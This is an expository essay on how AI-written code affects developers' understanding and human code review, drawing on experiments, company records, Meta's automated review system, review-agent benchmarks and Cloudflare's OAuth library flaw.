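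Asking the AI to explain its code had mixed results. The six students who asked the agent for explanations averaged only 64%. But PPC Land reports that in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had the assistant generate code and then checked their understanding of it scored 86% on the quiz, the highest of any group. They took 24 minutes on average, about as long as the developers without AI, so the assistant saved them little time. This group was only part of the 26 people who had the assistant, so it may have been very small. Perhaps a question about a particular piece of code is more useful than a request such as "explain the whole project", but neither experiment tested that.

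None of the researchers assigned these habits at random, so better programmers may just be more likely to check their work. The evidence about expectations is somewhat firmer. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 people in each, on handing part of a mental task to an external aid. People who relied on the aid did better at the task but worse on a surprise memory test. When people had to use the aid but knew the test was coming, the harm almost vanished. The mutation and game experiments both hid the later test from participants, and only 16% of the students said they had expected to extend their game. Developers who know they will have to explain or maintain the code may therefore remember more of it than these results suggest.

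### What people report from longer projects

No experiment has followed a team for months, so the evidence about longer periods comes from what people report. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates in Sweden. The students worked in teams of four to six on an app that tracked moods, steps and activities. The project lasted eight weeks and was divided into two-week stages.

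Students often accepted code that worked, then found that they didn't understand it when they had to change it. One wrote of then struggling with even the simplest syntax of the language. Another avoided this problem, writing of AI code that "I rewrote it and made sure I understood it before I used it". These accounts are useful descriptions of how the problem develops. But Ahmad did not measure comprehension, and there was no group without AI, so some of the students might have had just as much trouble understanding a teammate's code.

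Professional developers report similar delays. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* collects 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, most of them articles by practitioners. Some writers say that a gap in understanding may go unnoticed until an incident. In one account, a repair that would have taken ten minutes for somebody who knew the system becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation". Other writers describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and newcomers who can't find anyone to explain past decisions because nobody remembers making them.

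Several writers say that reviews get shallower as the volume of code grows, and one says that the difficult work ends up with the few people on the team who still know the system well. Another points out that reviewers normally trust an author to understand her own code, and that they can no longer safely assume she does. If that is right, a reviewer has to check more of the code herself when she also has more of it to read.

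The sources can't show how common any of this is. The search terms included "loss of understanding" and "lack of understanding", so developers who had used agents for a year without trouble were unlikely to turn up. Many of the writers had also read one another. The number of articles peaked in March 2026, the month after a widely read post by Storey, although the researchers left out articles that only restated her position.

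The practitioners also suggest ways for a team to notice the problem. The team could track how long it takes to recover from failures, how many changes cause a failure, and how often it reverts a change because nobody had understood an unusual case. All of these can get worse for other reasons, and one source concedes that none measures understanding directly. Asking two engineers to explain a file that changes often would be a more direct test.

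Most of their remedies have people work directly with the code again. One writer defines the functions and data types herself and leaves only the implementation to the AI. Another has pairs of developers retype a complicated generated algorithm and discuss it as they go. The experiments give some support to retyping, though it sounds wasteful, because people who wrote more of the code themselves generally understood more.

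Some builders of coding agents are considering a different response, which is to keep the specifications, tests and surrounding infrastructure, and have the code rebuilt from them when necessary. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this "regenerative software". It reports interviews with 20 builders at 12 organisations and a survey of another 80, and lists comprehension debt among six main challenges. Naur also favoured starting again, but he expected people to do the rebuilding and to form a new theory along the way. If an agent does it, people need to understand only the specifications and tests, which may be much shorter than the code. But those have to contain everything that matters. If nobody had written down that the warehouse program splits lines at every comma, the first rebuild could put the commas back into the addresses.

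## A company that doubled its output, and what happened to human review

The experiments on comprehension lasted a few hours at most, but a company's records can cover years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to study an unnamed, mid-sized company that sells customer support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff and set a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Developers could use the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code with no spending limit.

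The company doubled its output in about ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as created by AI.

### How much of the increase came from AI

The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Early adopters were already opening far more pull requests before they had the AI tools, so comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared each developer's output with their own earlier output. To account for other changes at the company, they also measured how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

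Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month, starts using AI in August, and then opens 26. Over the same period, a colleague whose AI use hasn't changed goes from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose by 30%, but a rise of 10% would apparently have happened anyway. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives 1.18, so the estimated gain from AI is about 18%. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could make this comparison many times.

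By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026, output was an estimated 1.5 times what it would have been without AI. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone in the same months, which may include some effects of AI that the method can't separate out. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, one of which could have been due to chance. AI therefore fairly clearly raised output, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

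Developers mostly didn't split the same work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers were active on only about one more day a month. Reviewers therefore had more and longer changes to read.

### Who reviewed the extra changes

The company also hired people, so its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to 1.5 times. That works out to about 2.1 times as many pull requests per reviewer (He and colleagues give 2.0, presumably from unrounded figures).

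Some increase like this was hard to avoid. Output per developer doubled, and the number of active developers must also have grown about 1.5 times to produce the total. If the people who write the changes also review them, doubling each person's output doubles the amount each person has to review. Hiring more engineers doesn't fix this if the new ones use agents too.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with only a silent approval stayed at about half. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these shares to a company that goes from 100 pull requests to 310.

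| Type of review | Before (100 pull requests) | After (310 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

Substantive reviews fell as a share, but their number rose about 1.7-fold (0.21 × 3.1 / 0.39). Changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Changes that at least one person reviewed rose about 2.4-fold, or 1.6-fold per reviewer, so each reviewer's load grew less than the 2.1 figure suggests.

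These calculations assume that the shares and the volume start from the same period, which is uncertain. The 3.1 figure compares April 2026 with January to April 2025, but He and colleagues give no starting date for the 39%. Among merged pull requests, the substantive share peaked at about 48% before the target was announced. If that peak is the right starting point, substantive reviews grew only about 1.4-fold.

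People commented on more changes in total than before, but the median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. To keep the substantive share at 39%, each reviewer would have had to comment on about twice as many changes. For the median reviewer, that is only about three more a month, but a few people do a very large number of the reviews, and they probably have the least time to spare.

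The fall in comments doesn't have to mean that reviewers became careless. AI reviewers may have dealt with the naming and formatting that people used to comment on. He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled changes with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. So reviewers don't seem to have singled out agents' changes for lighter treatment, at least within a given month. (In public GitHub projects, by contrast, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that 400 repeat reviewers approved more of the agents' changes and wrote fewer comments as they gained experience.)

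Waiting times suggest that the company sped up merging again by sending fewer changes through substantive review. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took as long as 66 hours or more from first commit to merge, and this figure had fallen by early 2026. For changes that got a substantive review, the same figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI review and automatic approval clear some changes.

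Unlike the comparison within each developer, these review figures are trends for one company as a whole. They can't show how much review would have declined if managers had made different decisions about the extra code.

### Reverts and bug fixes

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen if weaker review let more defects through. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times.

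They also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-written changes. Within seven days of merging one, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which a defect would not cause, so these authors were apparently just busier. The remaining difference could easily be chance, and the result after 14 days was similar.

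Less reassuringly, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than new features (2.1 times) or pull requests overall. More defects may have been getting through, with engineers repairing them instead of reverting the changes, or agents may have made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. AI tools also write more regular titles, which makes bug fixes easier to recognise and may account for some of the increase.

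The company may have given up reviews that weren't preventing much trouble. Few of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted dealt with defects, so a company might lose many comments without letting many more defects through. Automated reviewers and tests may have caught some of what people no longer looked for. And since the number of substantive reviews still rose, people may have saved their comments for the changes that needed them most.

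The other reading is that reverts and quick fixes miss slow damage. Engineers revert a change when it breaks something visibly. In the shop, someone would have reverted the quotation marks as soon as the labels came out wrong. But nobody reverts a second function for formatting addresses if it works, even though the program now has two to maintain. Group B's successors took years to make the compiler's structure useless, and the company had been using AI heavily for less than a year. Much of its extra output also went into newer code. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance.

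He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and they claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. The records give the first reading some support for faults that show up within weeks, but they contain almost nothing about whether the changes fitted the system or whether anyone still understood it.

### Changes that Meta merges without a human reviewer

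Meta has had a similar surge in code output. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person had 105.9% more significant lines than a year earlier. The average developer also submitted 51% more changes a month, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If both averages describe roughly the same changes, the average developer was producing about 3.1 times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

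Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which merges some changes without human review and sends the rest to people. It first excludes certain code, such as anything open-source. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause a failure in the live service. Only the safest half of changes from trusted automated sources go further, and by default only the safest 5% of changes by people do. A language model then reads each of these changes and must rate its confidence that every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code, as at least 8 out of 10. RADAR merges changes from automated sources that pass after a delay, during which a person can still object.

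By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system picks changes because they look safe, so these rates don't by themselves show that human review is unnecessary. Adams and colleagues describe a risk threshold that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then contain the remaining 40%, so a flagged change would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even if both got the same review. To find out what human review adds, Meta would have to send a random sample of the low-risk changes to people and compare the results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

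They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", although no reduction can exceed 100%. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) takes this to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%.

It still makes sense to save people's attention for risky changes, but fewer people may then learn what is happening in the code. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off is currently favourable, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those that people usually review, but they say this may change as automation expands. Removing unused code probably teaches a reviewer little, while a small change to how a file marks its addresses might look just as routine and matter a great deal to the warehouse.

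Meta has been trying a tool that recovers some of the reasons behind the changes that people still read. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., 2026) describes how the tool infers the developer's purpose from her conversation with the agent and other records. In another step, a model describes in words what the code does, and the tool scores how far that description diverges from the inferred purpose. It also points out the parts of the change that most need a person's attention. In early use, 90.2% of ratings of the inferred purposes were favourable. The tool could help a reviewer who has nobody to ask, or who notices that the agent has done something nobody requested. It would not have helped the shop, because the agent did what the complaint asked and nobody mentioned the warehouse.

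### What reviewers reported at another large company

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and collected 2,590 survey responses at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Among respondents who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

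More respondents also said that authors who couldn't explain or justify a change had become more common (49%) than less common (26%). But more said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common (47%) than more common (20%). This could be because agents write good descriptions for authors who understand less of their own code.

The survey also gives some support to the hope that reviewers will use the attention they save on harder problems. About 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, and only 14% disagreed. But 62% said reviewing felt less like mentoring, and 43% agreed that it had become less valuable for keeping up an understanding of the codebase, while 38% disagreed. These are impressions, so they can't show whether the reviewers judged design any better than before.

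Most respondents (82%) had used AI review themselves. Most of those asked said it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Even so, people who used it found it slightly harder, on average, to keep up than people who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the fullest queues are the most likely to turn to AI, in which case the comparison could hide a real benefit.

There are also reasons to expect AI review alone to fall short. Of the respondents, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too wordy or complex at least that often. The comments also gave reviewers more to read, since 89% said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. Faster reviews also don't reduce the number of changes, so if authors keep submitting more, reviewers will spend the time they save on one change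 reviewing the next.

### Which remedies reviewers found useful

Newman and colleagues also listed 14 remedies other than having AI do the reviewing. Respondents said which ones they had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most. The table shows some of the answers.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Author reviews the change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
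| Reviewer gets more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Change must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| Company blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Company offers review training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

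The most popular remedy is for the author to do the first review, by hand or with an AI tool. That removes some faults before they take up a colleague's time. It may also help the author understand the code, since the students who understood their programs best in Qiao and colleagues' experiment were those who kept going back to inspect them. An author who only forwards the AI tool's comments to the coding agent would probably learn much less.

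This ranking favors common remedies, because people could only vote for what they had used or seen. Among people who knew of each remedy, the share who put it in their top two was about two-thirds for self-review, over 70% for context on intent, about five in six for training, and only about a third for extra people or hours. These shares favor less common remedies instead, because someone who had met only one remedy had nothing else to choose. Newman and colleagues also warn that remedies people call helpful may not work. Only 9% of the people they emailed gave usable responses.

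Developers may also not want to spend extra hours reviewing. In earlier research that Houck cites, they said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, or roughly three hours of a 40-hour week. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey reported spending six to ten hours a week on it. Houck would rather see teams follow older advice to keep changes small, explain them well and protect reviewers' time.

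For companies that set output targets, He and colleagues recommend adding targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. This tracking seems easy, since the review records already exist, and it would show managers where they may be wrongly assuming that someone understands the code.

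A limit on the size of changes is also easy to enforce, but an agent can split a large change into ten small ones. Each would be easier to read, though someone would still have to work out whether the ten belong together.

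## Reviewers who start from an AI's review: an experiment with 29 developers

At the customer support company, an AI system was reviewing 84% of changes by early 2026, so people could often read its comments before they read the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether starting from an AI's review helps reviewers find more problems. They used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but they also wrote some reviews themselves to imitate a much better tool.

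### Three ways to start a review

The 29 participants had all worked as professional developers and had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The code they reviewed came from six programs, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a number converter, each written in both Java and Python. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long, and the researchers had planted 48 issues in them. Most were weaknesses such as duplicated code or a comment that didn't match the code. The rest (22% in Java and 36% in Python) were defects. In the Java number converter, for example, the hexadecimal option used base 8 instead of base 16.

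The researchers asked each participant to review three programs. Participants reviewed one without any AI comments. For another, they started from a review by GPT-4, and could delete or reword its comments and add their own. For the last, they started from an idealised review that pointed out every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers had written this review but told participants that a tool had generated it. Not everyone finished, so the analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 of each kind.

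| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Idealised review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied at the start (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

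Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 gave them. Their final reviews were longer than the unaided ones but contained no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated all the issues from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious). The planted issues averaged 2.2 and GPT-4's other suggestions averaged 1.6, so the extra length came mostly from minor points. GPT-4 had missed the hexadecimal bug.

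With only 24 reviews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error ranges from about halving those odds to about doubling them.

The AI reviews didn't save time either, even when every comment was correct. People still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Average times in the table are longer with AI reviews, but the difference could be due to chance. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern at Beko, a home appliance maker that had introduced a review tool based on GPT-4. Pull request authors marked 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved, yet the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The study compared times before and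 after the tool was introduced, and the trend differed between projects, so other changes at Beko may explain some of the rise.

### Automation bias and other explanations

Automation bias could explain why reviewers accepted most of GPT-4's comments and missed much of what it left out. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and people working alone found about half. If reviewers who started from these reviews had also found half of the issues GPT-4 missed, they would have reported about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5). They reported about 50%, so they added very little to GPT-4's reviews.

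Part of that shortfall probably has a more innocent cause, which is that some issues are hard for both GPT-4 and people, whereas the 71% is based on the assumption that they miss different ones. Reviewers may also have lost patience. Someone who has checked nine comments and listed twelve issues may feel that the job is done, much as some of Braz and colleagues' participants stopped once they had found an ordinary bug. The reviewers here did keep searching to some extent, adding an average of 4.7 issues of their own.

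The 89% is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because many of GPT-4's comments were valid, so a careful reviewer would have kept them too. The researchers would have had to deliberately include bad comments to find out whether people accept them.

Tufano and colleagues also found that reviewers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed to. Each reviewer commented on about as many lines as before, but different reviewers chose the same ones. The study measured which lines people commented on, not where they looked. Three people who keep the same AI comments will share those lines even if each read the whole program, so some of the overlap is automatic. The overlap still matters for a team because a second reviewer who starts from the same AI review is less likely to raise something new.

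The published analysis pools all the planted issues. Comparing the groups on only the issues GPT-4 missed would separate these explanations better. If people who had seen its review found fewer of those issues than people who hadn't, the review must have drawn their attention away.

Other experiments that Tufano and colleagues summarise suggest that reviewers' attention is easy to steer, with or without AI. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 people review changes with the files in different orders, and people were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. Spadini and colleagues showed some of their 85 participants comments from earlier reviewers, which helped them notice certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. So starting from someone else's comments can help when those comments draw attention to something useful.

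### Newer agents and 1,800 known bugs

Current review agents give useful leads much more often than GPT-4 did. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark called CRBugBench. ("Lights-off" means that AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human supervision.) The benchmark contains 1,800 code changes, each with a known bug. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large codebases at one company.

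For half of the open-source changes, a human reviewer had caught the bug before merging. For the other half, people discovered the bug later, and the researchers traced it to the change that introduced it. The agent received the project as it stood at the time, along with the change and its description, but no hint that anything was wrong. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three models from different companies judged whether any finding matched the bug. The table shows, for some of the ten models tested, how often one of the top five findings matched.

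| Model | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs discovered after merging | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall. Reviewing each change took it about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Much of the improvement came from Opus 5 writing longer lists of comments. If only the top finding counts, the share of bugs found rises from 36% to 42%. To get the full benefit of the newer model, a person has to read nearly three times as many comments.

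The agents did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and changes that were bug fixes. They were much better at finding bugs visible in the diff than bugs that required knowledge of the rest of the project. On the company's code, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the diff, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. A drop of that size would leave the best agent finding about half of the bugs. The agents may also have seen some of the open-source fixes during training, which would make their scores on that code too high.

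The leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code and sometimes relied on written descriptions of it. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the description and a code comment both explained what a condition was supposed to do. Every model endorsed the condition, although it did something else.

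In the shop example, an agent like this would have a good chance of noticing that the new quotation marks fail when an address already contains a quotation mark, but it would be much less likely to think of the warehouse program.

Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes the tool that the agents ran in. The changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of them. The results may therefore not apply to faults in code that agents write.

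Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs. They count every bug that people originally caught, which is half of the total by design, and add the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 found. The estimate assumes that people would still catch all the same bugs after reading the agent's comments, which Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt. In the worst case, reviewers would report only what the agent had flagged, and the pair would catch 71.9%.

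But even that is well above the 50% that people caught alone. GPT-4 found fewer of the planted issues than unaided people did, so relying on it was risky. If a tool finds more bugs than its users do, a reviewer who simply follows its comments may catch more than one who ignores them. The reviewer would lose most on problems that people are better at noticing, which in CRBugBench were maintainability problems. The agents were better at finding severe bugs and faults that make a program unreliable.

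### How many of the comments are worth reading

Every change in CRBugBench contains a bug, so it can't measure how often an agent objects to correct code. Opus 5 also makes about five comments per change that are not about the known bug, and the benchmark doesn't record whether those comments are right.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) comes closer by measuring what share of an agent's comments are useful, meaning that they identify the known defect or make another valid suggestion. On 174 changes from 11 Python projects, 78% of the comments from the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged the tool by how sensible its comments seemed would overestimate how many defects it catches. The two best systems each found about a third of the defects, but their rates of useful comments differed by 17 percentage points.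 The judges were again models, and they disagreed about the exact levels, so these comparisons are more reliable than the percentages.

A third is far below Opus 5's 71.9%, which seems to be mostly because Pereira and colleagues tested older or smaller models. GPT-5 mini was tested on both benchmarks. It found 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that people had discovered after merging, the kind most similar to the defects in CR-Bench-v2.

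The same team's earlier benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), showed that agents designed to report every hidden issue tend to produce more noise. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests on GitHub and found that projects merged 45% of those that only AI agents had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes this gap to noisy comments, but that is doubtful, because people may never have looked at changes they didn't want, leaving those with only an AI review.

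### Does AI review restore oversight or move the problem?

The case for AI review is that it lets the same person find more in the same time. Some developers in the discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analysed argued that AI help strengthens reviewers' skills, as better tools have done before. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that reviewers become supervisors of several specialised agents, with people keeping the key decisions. The paper doesn't test this proposal.

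Checking a comment is also often much easier than finding the problem. Someone who reads that the hexadecimal option uses base 8 can confirm it in seconds, and reviewers who started from the idealised comments kept nearly all of them. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2024 that models trained to criticise model-written code caught more bugs than unaided people, according to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). When the code contained mistakes a model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own system, and people can prefer a critique that is wrong.

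The case against relying on an AI's review is that it can miss problems. GPT-4's review of the Python stopwatch listed no issues, although the program contained four planted ones. The only way to check an empty review is to review the code. A person who approves a change because an agent found nothing wrong is trusting that agent instead of the one that wrote the code.

That trust is riskier if both agents make the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family share so much of their training that a second one adds little, especially if it has only the code to go by and no independent statement of what the code should do. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of the bugs, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses. Together they miss

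*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 40% of the mistakes, both miss the same 16% when *r* is 0, 28% when it is 0.5, and 40% when it is 1, in which case the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Similarly, the value of a reviewer to a writer depends on how often the reviewer misses the particular mistakes that the writer makes.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested an obvious solution, which is to use a reviewer from a different company. Song planted 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The data also have problems. Song threw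 out one set of reviews because there was no way to confirm that a model had written them unaltered.

Yang and colleagues found no advantage in mixing models. Three combined reviews by different models found slightly fewer bugs in their top five than three combined reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol. Any advantage may also shrink as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for how often they are right.

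None of this measures the problem directly. Song used planted errors rather than mistakes Claude had made through its own blind spots, and the bugs in Yang and colleagues' study mostly came from people. A direct test would collect mistakes that one model makes naturally, then compare how many that model finds with how many an equally capable different model finds.

Different training also doesn't help when both models are given the same misleading text. In the Selenium example, models from two companies accepted the same false description. This could also happen when an agent builds one mistaken assumption into its code, test and description. A specification written by someone else could expose the mistake, if it covers the point the agent got wrong.

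### Reading the code before the AI's comments

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the AI's. This should help different reviewers keep noticing different things, and the AI's comments could still add what people had missed. The proposal is sensible, but the experiment did not test it. It would also take longer than relying on either review alone, and many reviewers are already short of time.

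*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two versions of an AI review assistant. One showed developers a summary with possible concerns before they began, and the other responded only when asked. The researchers write that with the second version, reviewers examined all the code without unconsciously depending on the AI's first hints. The experiment studied developers' experiences, so it doesn't show whether they found more defects.

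Either approach would change the way many people now work. Of the AI users Newman and colleagues surveyed, 79% used AI to understand a change and guide their review, and 46% had it generate comments and chose which to post. In answer to another question, 57% said they had used AI comments on a change to understand it or to decide where to look. That guidance may be worth some loss of independence for a reviewer facing unfamiliar code.

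Better explanations seem less promising. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that developers trusted an AI reviewer more when it gave fuller explanations, but followed its recommendations most often when it gave only some explanation. Trusting the AI more or agreeing with it more often does not enable reviewers to both follow its good recommendations and reject its bad ones.

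Yang and colleagues advise teams to build a benchmark from bugs in their own past changes and to repeat the test as models improve. A team could also use these changes to test its reviewers. It could show half of them the agent's comments at the start and the other half only after they had submitted their own. It could then count how many bugs each group found that the agent had missed.

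## Three projects: AI-written code read in full, refused, and accepted on tests

In 2025 and 2026, three projects had to decide whether to accept large amounts of AI-written code. Cloudflare's engineers read every line of a security library before publishing it. The maintainers of the OCaml compiler declined a change of more than 13,000 lines. The developer of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, merged about a million lines after reading only some of them, because the code passed the old version's tests.

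### Cloudflare's OAuth library

In early 2025, the internet company Cloudflare (2025) published workers-oauth-provider, a library for programs that run on its servers. The library implements OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on someone's account at another service without learning their password. Cloudflare labelled the library beta at the time.

Claude wrote most of the code for Cloudflare's OAuth provider library. Kenton Varda, the lead engineer, began as an AI sceptic and expected to laugh at the code. *Cloudflare's OAuth provider written by Claude* quotes him as saying that it "actually looked pretty good" and that when something was wrong, he told the AI to fix it. He also published his prompts. In the library's README, the introductory document that comes with the code, Cloudflare states that security experts who already knew the relevant standards reviewed every line against those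 standards, and that this was not vibe coding.

The flaw they missed concerned redirect addresses, the web addresses to which an OAuth server sends users after they approve an app. Suppose a user wants a calendar app to read her account at some service. The app sends her browser to the service's OAuth server, along with the app's ID and a redirect address. Once she approves, the server sends her browser to that address with a short-lived code attached. The app then exchanges the code for a token that gives it access to her account.

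Whoever controls the redirect address receives the code. The app's developer therefore registers the permitted addresses in advance, and the server has to compare the address in each request with that list. In simplified form, the comparison takes three lines:

```ts
if (!client.redirectUris.includes(request.redirectUri)) {
  throw new Error("Unknown redirect address");
}
```

Cloudflare's library had no such check at the stage where the user gives approval. The flaw became public on 30 April 2025 and is catalogued as security vulnerability CVE-2025-4143.

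An attacker could make a link containing the calendar app's real ID and an address he controlled, then lure the user to a malicious page that opened it. If the server had stored her earlier approval of the app, it might send him a code without prompting her again. He could then potentially steal her credentials for that server and impersonate her, according to CERT CVE's *CVE-2025-4143*. The library did check the address later, when someone exchanged a code for a token, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-4143*. But the attacker would already have the code by then, and might be able to pass the check by giving a legitimate address.

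It isn't clear who found the flaw. The official record, MITRE's *Missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), lists its discovery as "UNKNOWN". An assessment added the day after the disclosure lists no exploitation.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025) reproduces the published description of the flaw, which includes a statement from the library's author, evidently Varda. According to the statement, he was well aware of the requirement and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but he forgot to make sure the check was in the code and so "knew what he was doing but flubbed it". The description also calls the omission a well-known, basic mistake.

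One missed flaw is weak evidence about the quality of the whole review. The reviewers may have caught one of two serious flaws in Claude's first version, or nineteen of twenty, and outsiders would see one missed flaw either way. The miss also doesn't show that Claude's code was worse than a person's, because people make the same mistake when they write OAuth code by hand.

It does show that experts can read every line with security in mind and still miss a basic flaw that they know about. Many of Braz and colleagues' participants missed flaws because they weren't thinking about security, but that is unlikely to be the explanation here. The more likely problem is that the flaw was missing code, which a reviewer won't notice by checking each existing line against the standard. She would have to take each requirement in the standard and look for the code that meets it. A test could also catch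 the flaw by sending an unregistered address and failing unless the server refused it.

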